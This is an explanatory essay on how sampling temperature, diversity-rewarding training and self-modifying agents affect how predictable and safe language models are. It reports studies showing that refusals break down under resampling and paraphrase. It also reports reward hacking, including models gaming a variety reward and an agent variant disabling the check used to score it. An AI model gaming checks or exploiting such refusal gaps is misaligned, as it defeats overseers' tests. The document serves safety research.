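Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds between two tokens. In the example, odds of 148 to 1 between the first and third tokens become 12 to 1. Odds of a trillion to one would become a million to one, so the less likely token would still be very unlikely in any single draw. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly among tokens that were already possible, without adding new ones.

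Unlike novelty search, a high sampling temperature does not penalize repetition. Lowering the temperature again also restores the old behavior completely. Rewarding variety during training, for example with an entropy bonus, changes the network's weights, and no setting can undo that change.

### More original text, or less coherent text?

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, had a model write stories at different temperatures. Higher temperatures correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

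Raising the temperature seems to produce some real gain in originality, up to a point. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) counts text as novel only if it is both original and good. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, the base version of the open model OLMo kept producing more unusual word sequences, but novelty by the paper's measure rose at first and then fell because quality dropped. A better method of excluding unlikely tokens can delay that drop. On 100 story prompts, *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that quality generally fell significantly with temperature under every method except its own.

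The damage from a higher temperature is concentrated at a few positions in the text. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of accuracy in mathematical reasoning to wrong tokens chosen at sensitive positions, where one bad token spoils what follows. They trained a small classifier to recognize these positions and used greedy decoding there, which gave a better balance between variety and accuracy. The same pattern should matter for safety, since the first words of a reply often determine whether it is a refusal.

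### Refusals that depend on the draw

Safety tests often give a model each harmful request only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 such requests 20 times each, once for every combination of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws). Another model judged whether each reply refused, complied partly or complied fully. The verdict varied across the 20 replies for 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model.

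Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of requests whose verdict changed between seeds from 5–12% to 13–24%. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some of those replies were too incoherent to count as help, so the low rate is little evidence that randomness makes a model safer. The results do show that individual decisions can become less stable without the overall compliance rate rising.

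Instability also varied by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen suggests that training gives clearer guidance on self-harm than on whether reproducing a text is harmful. An overseer could therefore guess which kinds of request will be unstable.

Some of the apparent inconsistency came from the judge. Verdicts changed on 27% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B with one judge and on 32% with another. Even so, single tests of this model became less reliable as the temperature rose. A single reply matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

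Much higher temperatures weaken refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. At temperature 2, with ten samples per prompt, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. For 14.5–38.2% of those prompts, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse.

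If every refusal were equally likely to fail, an 8.1% failure rate would affect about 57% of prompts within ten samples. The actual share was much lower, partly because the 8.1% includes garbled replies and probably also because the failures cluster on certain prompts. At temperature 2, only 0.7–1.4% of samples were harmful for prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding.

To preserve refusals at high temperature, Howard and colleagues also tested a program that begins each reply with greedy decoding and checks whether it opens as a refusal. If it does, the program returns the greedy reply. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2–4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. The program protects only refusals that the model would have given at temperature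 zero.

How much a higher temperature affects safety depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 and found no discernible difference in harmfulness for models based on Mistral. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attacks on two models succeeded more often as the temperature rose, and on one benchmark the increase was sharp above 0.8. Looser top-p settings had a milder effect.

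Other choices can matter at least as much as temperature. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. The effect was smaller at the other three sizes and not clearly different from zero in the largest. Among five versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning on different kinds of tasks, the unsafe share on one benchmark ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, a much larger difference than moving the temperature from 0 to 1 makes.

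### Forecasting what is too rare to see

Testing a model with greedy decoding can make it look much safer than it is in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, comparing a single greedy reply with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
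|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the number of replies and the temperature, but changing only the number would make little difference, because without randomness the model would return nearly the same reply each time. For many requests the probability of harm was low but not zero, which matters when a service answers millions of questions a day.

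Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues instead sample from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then correct for the alteration. A reply that is 100 times more likely from the copy than from the original counts as one hundredth of a reply. This lets them estimate a harmful reply's probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't use it on a commercial system.

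They also found that small changes of wording can greatly change the probability of harm. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about five in a trillion. The most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 1.5 in a thousand, which is 300 million times higher. An estimate as low as the first is surely rough, but the estimates for other requests also shifted by several orders of magnitude, so testing one phrasing provides little evidence about the others.

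Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst case among many questions from a small sample. For each test question, they estimate the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behavior. They then measure how the highest *p* grows with the number of questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for extremes such as record floods, suggests that −ln *p* for the worst question often shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten.

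Suppose −ln *p* is 8 for the worst of 100 questions and 4 for the worst of 1,000, which means probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%. If the halving continues, −ln *p* will be 2 for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of 14% and 37%. A developer who has tested only 1,000 questions would then expect at least one of 100,000 questions in real use to get the bad reply more than a third of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

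Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This margin is wide, but seeing no failures in 900 tests would provide no estimate at all. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those in real use, which would no longer be true if users adapted to the model's refusals. They checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while real services handle billions of questions.

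In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared forecasts of model misbehavior with real use. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies and later in real traffic, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

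The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the tools the model could use. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast for that model would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The replies in both settings were sampled randomly, but the rates were still roughly predictable.

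Overall, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more useful where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it predicted the direction of those changes correctly 84% of the time.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that this kind of simulation can't measure how often very rare events happen. They used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often artificially generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Their estimates don't apply to ordinary use. But because they used greedy decoding throughout, their results show that unusual prompts can cause rare, extreme behavior without any randomness in the reply.

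### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, though it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

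The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from that token on.

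Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the usual software took 26 seconds and the improved version of the new software took 42. Commercial services generally don't offer this repeatability. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

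Rounding matters mostly for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding should therefore leave a firm refusal unchanged but may change a borderline one, which probably explains some of the changed verdicts Larsen saw at temperature zero.

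Testing at temperature 0 can also mislead if people use the system at a higher temperature. GYROval cites an example from the researcher Miller in which moving from temperature 1 to 0 changed a model's expected score on true-or-false questions from 2/3 to 3/4. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, so the model always gives the more probable answer, right or wrong, even when the difference in probability is slight.

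Some developers do not let users set a model's temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this restriction for GPT-5 and describes three runs in which the model wrote software test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### Random and systematic failures

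Suppose two models each fail on 20% of attempts. The first always fails on the same 20 of 100 questions, while the second has a 20% chance of failing on each. A tester who runs the questions once sees about the same score for both, but the two need different treatment. The tester can list the first model's failures and warn people about them. With the second, taking the majority of five answers cuts the failure rate to about 6%, but anyone who asks the same question ten times has an 89% chance of at least one failure.

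Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference in real models by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

One study divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, generally with at least 30 attempts at each.

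Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. So individual failures can become harder to predict as tasks get longer, even if no one raises the temperature or rewards novelty.

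Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. This works for exam questions, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, which left little room for a flawed measure. They accept that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve, because better optimization would not remove it. The Lego arm failed because its objective was wrong, so lowering the temperature would not have made it stack the blocks.

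### Which kind of prediction suffers

A higher temperature mainly makes individual outputs harder to predict. The rate of a given behavior remains predictable if testers use the same temperature as the deployed system, draw several replies to each prompt and use realistic prompts. Raising the temperature after the tests makes the measured rates out of date, but anyone who knows the new setting can measure them again, since the model itself has not changed.

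Predictions that a model will *never* do something are weak at any temperature. Unless the sampler excludes low-probability tokens, softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, and a higher temperature only makes overseers and users more likely to see the improbable ones. Lowering the temperature makes these tokens rarer but doesn't rule them out, because a different prompt can make them the most probable. A firm limit has to come from something other than sampling, such as a restriction on which files and networks the model can access.

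## What changes when language models are trained to give varied answers?

Temperature only reshapes the probabilities a model computes. Training can concentrate those probabilities so much that random sampling hardly changes the answer. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two ways. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and the preferred kind becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each answer, for example by checking the solution to a math problem. Both tend to narrow the range of answers, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse. Some developers try to widen the range again with diversity rewards, which raise the score of answers that differ from the model's other answers.

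An ordinary reward doesn't encourage a model to vary its answers. If two answers to a question both score 1, a model that always gives the first gets as much reward as one that alternates. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that a model can always get the maximum ordinary reward by giving a single answer to each question. In practice, a model tends to settle on whichever good answer became more likely early in training.

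### How narrow the answers are

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that are now old, asking each question ten times at temperature 1 and counting the different answers. Two answers counted as different if someone who had seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names did not count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models varied more. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. The most varied model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 6.74, but it scored lower than GPT-4o on a measure that also counts quality. Eight people from a single institution gave more varied answers than most of the models.

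Models from different companies also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per question from each of 25 models and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each question. If every model had its own style, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

The Artificial Hivemind paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, for which it reports two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 more recent models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried.

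Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas about the same question still passed the paper's similarity threshold. The paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a question doesn't explain all of the similarity. But without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say how much narrower the models' answers are than people's.

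In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of each model's rhymes, compared with about 12% in a collection of published human poems. That collection has only 1,442 poems, and the most common 1% tends to cover more in a larger collection, so the true gap is probably smaller. The models could produce other rhymes, since each used at least 9,817 different pairs.

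These studies measured finished models, so they can't show how much of the narrowness came from training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. After training, the model scored higher on the puzzles, but on hard mathematics problems it tried out fewer tentative ideas (0.6 per attempt, down from 2.0) and abandoned an approach less often (0.08 times per attempt, down from 0.41). Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that a model which usually picks the right approach to a puzzle gains little reward from considering others.

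### Predictable answers and shared faults

A model whose answers vary little is easier to predict. For example, someone who guesses that its next metaphor about time will include a river is right four times out of five. Testers also have fewer kinds of answers to read.

When a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, a fault in that answer affects nearly everyone who asks. Suppose a thousand small companies ask a model for a login page, and it gives them all nearly the same code with the same security hole. An attacker who finds the hole can break into all thousand sites. A more varied model might make as many mistakes in total, but the mistakes would differ, and comparing several of its answers could reveal some of them. If models from different companies also give similar answers, a second model used as a monitor may miss the same faults as the model it checks. The studies of how similar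 models' answers are did not test this.

A model that usually gives similar answers can still produce many unusual ones. Someone who has read a hundred of its poems can predict how often "light" will turn up in the next hundred, but has seen very few of its thousands of rarer rhymes. Similarly, an overseer can predict how often the model's common behaviors will occur without having seen most of its rare ones.

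Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get more variety, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking for a different one while the earlier answers were still in the model's context. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased variety. But some prompting methods work better than others, and many developers want variety during training so that the model finds solutions it would otherwise miss.

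### Entropy bonuses

The oldest way to reward variety in training is to add an entropy bonus. If the model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and that answer has reward *r*ᵢ, training maximizes

Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + α*H*

The first term is the expected reward, *H* is the same entropy as before but with natural logarithms, and α sets the weight on entropy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot increase the total, so *r*ᵢ − α(ln *p*ᵢ + 1) must be the same for every answer, and *p*ᵢ is therefore proportional to exp(*r*ᵢ/α). This is the softmax formula again, with the reward in place of the model's score and α in place of the temperature.

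If one good answer is worth 1 and one bad answer is worth 0, training with a variety bonus of weight α gives the bad answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/α)). Real questions have far more bad answers than good ones, and the bonus gives each bad answer some probability.

| α | Bad share with one bad answer | Bad share with 1,000 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 87% |
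| 0.5 | 12% | 99.3% |

(Developers often also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps nonsense rarer than this.)

GX-Chen and colleagues object that an entropy bonus makes the highest-scoring policy give every answer some probability, no matter how bad the answer is, and that it can give a worse model a higher score than a better one. With a bonus weight of α = 0.5, a model that always gives the good answer scores 1, while one that gives the bad answer a fifth of the time scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.05, so training pushes toward the worse model.

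An entropy bonus can also make training unstable. In a small pilot by Maniparambil and colleagues, a model trained with an entropy bonus reached the same peak performance as one trained with their own novelty bonus, but it peaked at step 5 and then got worse. The model with the novelty bonus trained stably to step 20. They used the pilot to choose a method, and it is too small to settle which bonus is better.

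An entropy bonus rewards varied answers regardless of their content, so it rewards bad answers too. Several designs from 2026 reward variety only among answers that pass a quality test.

### Paying for unusual correct solutions

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to a problem, here six, and a program marks each one right or wrong. GRPO calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer. If four of the six answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.71 and each wrong one −1.41. If all six are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the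 problem.

ExTra adds a bonus for unusual right answers:

bonus = *c* × (1 − highest similarity to a remembered right answer)

Here *c*, the correctness gate, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To measure similarity, the program uses a small network to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The program compares each answer with the other right answers in its group and with a memory of up to six recent right answers to the problem. The memory resembles novelty search's archive, except that wrong answers get no reward for being new.

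Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems using a novelty bonus and a second technique that restarts failed problems from a promising intermediate step. Across six benchmarks, the model solved 52.0% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 47.1% under plain GRPO, and 73.2% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 66.4%. The novelty bonus alone raised these scores by 4.0 and 4.2 percentage points. On another small model, the full method raised them by only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

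When Hu and colleagues made the novelty bonus five times as large, single-attempt accuracy fell to 41.6%, well below plain GRPO. The gate still denied wrong answers any bonus, so too large a bonus can lower accuracy even when the gate works. Measuring novelty by unusual four-token sequences instead of embeddings reduced the share of problems solved in 16 attempts from 73.2% to 68.2%, probably because a model can earn that kind of bonus by rewording the same solution.

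### A quality threshold for open questions

No program can mark a poem right or wrong. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method for open questions that relies on a reward model, a network trained to score the quality of answers. The language model answers each question six times under six labels, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Leaving out the prefix "puts" it in its ordinary mode, in which it gives one normal answer. Each answer earns

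*w*₁ × quality + *w*₂ × *g* × *d* − penalties

where *d* is half of one minus the answer's similarity to the most similar of the other five answers. The gate *g* is 1 if the reward model's score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on the question. Before training, the developers score five answers from the original model and set the threshold at

lowest score + *a* × (highest score − average score)

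where *a* is a constant. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and *a* is 0.5, an answer needs a score of 3, which is below the original model's average of 4.

A Qwen3-8B model trained this way named 40 different shades of blue when asked 100 times to name one, compared with 18 for the original model. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Shorter training runs with other rewards show how much the gate contributed. Variety here is the average distance between answers to the same question, where 0 means the answers are identical.

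| Reward | Accuracy in ordinary mode | Accuracy with roles | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Variety only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus variety, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus variety, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus variety, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Variety behind the quality gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

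Without the gate, a large weight on variety ruined the answers the models gave under a role. The same models looked almost normal in ordinary mode, with accuracy above 60%, so a tester who tried only that mode would have missed the failure.

Some models also got around the gated reward by mixing languages or writing at unnecessary length, which made their answers look different from one another. The developers added penalties for both, and had to increase the language penalty greatly for one model, GLM-4-9B. That model also learned to begin with empty phrases such as "As a model...", because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Removing these phrases raised its quality score on NoveltyBench by about 20%.

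I would be most cautious about the largest gain in variety.

When the developers let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, variety on open questions rose from 0.136 to 0.909, while the model's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Schaeffer and colleagues report that answers to unrelated questions typically have a similarity of about 0.11, which is a distance of 0.89. This suggests that the model's answers to one question were about as far apart as answers to different questions, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different embeddings.

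### Novelty against a frozen model

Maniparambil and colleagues wanted to restore the tentative ideas and changes of approach that reinforcement learning had suppressed. They kept a frozen copy of the model from before that stage and paid for correct solutions that the copy would have found surprising. For each solution, they took the 100 tokens to which the copy gave the lowest probabilities and averaged −ln *p* over them to get a score *s*. The reward for a correct solution is then

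*R* = ordinary reward + 0.1 × (*s* − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *s* among the correct solutions to the same puzzle. The program limits the fraction to between −2 and 2, so the bonus lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Wrong solutions get no bonus.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 29 of them at least once in 32 attempts, and with the bonus it solved 36. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, but missed nine that the other solved. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so the evidence for a real gain on this test is weak. The change in behavior is clearer, with abandoned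 approaches returning to 0.41 per attempt and tentative ideas to 1.2.

Accuracy on Bridges, one of the trained puzzles, was lower with the bonus (46%) than without it (79.5%), though accuracy improved on two of the other three puzzles.

Anyone who has the frozen copy of the model can calculate any solution's surprise score at any point in training, because the copy never changes. But if testers approved that copy, the bonus rewards the model for departing from the behavior they approved. The gate limits the bonus to correct puzzle solutions, but the bonus also changed how the model approached mathematics.

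### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues do without a novelty score. They argue that a model should vary its answers when nobody is sure which answer is wanted, and they represent this uncertainty as several possible reward functions. Their method, ROSA, draws *n* answers and a reward function *R* at random, and maximizes the average of

max(*R*(*y*₁), …, *R*(*y*ₙ))

so that at least one answer in the set does well whichever reward function applies.

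Suppose half of users want a short proof and half want a detailed one, and the model gives each user two answers. If it always writes short proofs, it satisfies half of the users. If it picks one of the two kinds at random for each answer, with equal probability, a given user has a 75% chance of getting at least one answer that suits them. An answer that no user wants doesn't raise this chance, so the best policy never gives one, whereas the best policy under an entropy bonus sometimes does.

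The reward functions also determine how often each answer should appear. If 80% of users want the short proof, the best policy with two draws writes it 80% of the time. An overseer could therefore forecast these rates from the reward functions, at least in the simple case where the result has been proved. In that case, each function approves exactly one answer and training reaches the best policy.

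In a mathematics experiment with four reward functions that preferred different lengths, ROSA produced solutions of all four lengths and was as accurate overall as ordinary training. In another experiment, eight judges marked each solution, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, depending on the version. ROSA was more robust to the judges without the answer than ordinary training or methods that used only the lowest mark.

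### What a gate lets through

ExTra limits its novelty bonus to solutions that pass a checker, but the checker looks only at the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by an invalid argument also passes. Suppose five of six solutions are sound, each with a highest similarity of 0.9 to another solution, while the sixth is invalid and has a highest similarity of 0.4. All six pass, so plain GRPO gives each an advantage of 0. ExTra gives each sound solution an advantage of 0.1 and the invalid one 0.6, so it reinforces the invalid solution six times as strongly. Ordinary training also rewards a checker's mistakes when some answers in the group fail, but in this example the reward comes entirely from the novelty bonus. Accuracy rose overall in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so such cases can't have dominated there, but they could matter more where the checker is weaker.

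ROSA has a similar weakness. If eight equally trusted judges each approve a different answer and only one is right, the best policy under ROSA gives the right answer one time in eight. Keeping the answer each judge approves is sensible in mathematics, where one good solution among several is useful, but it is a poor rule for dangerous requests because a single harmful answer may be enough to do damage.

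### Refusals and honesty

None of the four training studies reports whether the model refused harmful requests as often after training as before. Hu and colleagues tested mathematics, Maniparambil and colleagues tested mathematics and puzzles, and GX-Chen and colleagues tested mathematics and small artificial tasks. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest to a safety measure with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods.

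| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 22.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 44.8% | 34.5% |

The results are mixed, and they come from the model's ordinary mode rather than from the roles that produce varied answers. A model can also choose true statements without being honest about its own actions. The paper warns that the method may produce answers that are more varied but misleading or unsafe.

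Refusals are worth checking separately because they are unusually uniform. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as a narrow set of responses that depend on little in the prompt beyond a rough signal of harm. In the paper's experiment, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, within roughly 100 training steps.

Six identical refusals would earn no diversity reward from MoDA, because the distance between them is zero. The model could earn some by wording its refusals differently, which would be harmless, or by answering the request. Whether an answer earned the reward would depend on the reward model. If the original model always refused in the same words, the threshold would be that refusal's score, and a harmful answer would meet it whenever the reward model scored the answer at least as high.

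Training only on mathematics or puzzles avoids this direct pressure, but the model may still become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Latif and colleagues found that OLMo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning on different kinds of tasks gave unsafe answers at very different rates. Maniparambil and colleagues already have two OLMo 3 models that differ only in the novelty bonus. Training each one took about 560 hours of processor time. Sending both models the same few hundred harmful requests, many times each, would take far less processor time and would show whether the bonus changed how often they refuse.

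## What happens when self-modifying agents keep an archive of new variants?

An agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that determines which tools the model can use, what text it sees and how often it may retry. Changing that program can change the agent's behavior without further training. An agent that writes software can rewrite its own program, and the new version can do the same. The best-known system of this kind keeps its variants in an archive, somewhat as novelty search does. One of those variants disabled the check that researchers were using to score it.

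### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from an idea of Schmidhuber's, the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real agent, so they test each new version instead. The search begins with one simple agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

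1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show another model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task the parent failed, and have it propose one general improvement.
3. Let the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code.

About half of the children passed the last step. The archive keeps every child that passed, including any that score worse than their parents or nearly duplicate a stored agent. Novelty affects only the choice of parents, not admission to the archive.

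If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is its number of working children, its weight in that choice is

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are excluded. Here is how the rule would work in an archive of three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Performance factor | Exploration factor | Weight | Chance |
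|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 20% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 58% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 22% |

The rule multiplies the two factors, so there is no fixed split between performance and exploration. Among agents without children, one that solves 50% of tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight drops just below that of the weaker agent, if the weaker agent still has none.

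Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus". It depends on how many children an agent has, much as the older curiosity rewards depend on how many times a place has been visited. Because it doesn't compare agents' code or behavior, an agent that does something bizarre gets the same bonus as one that changes a comment if both have the same number of children.

### From 20% to 50%

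The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a 50-task subset.

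| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it couldn't undo a bad change, which requires only a backup. The greedy version is therefore a better test of exploration. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench, while the gap on Polyglot was four tasks out of 50. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its final score was fairly repeatable. Repeated runs of the greedy version would make the comparison more convincing.

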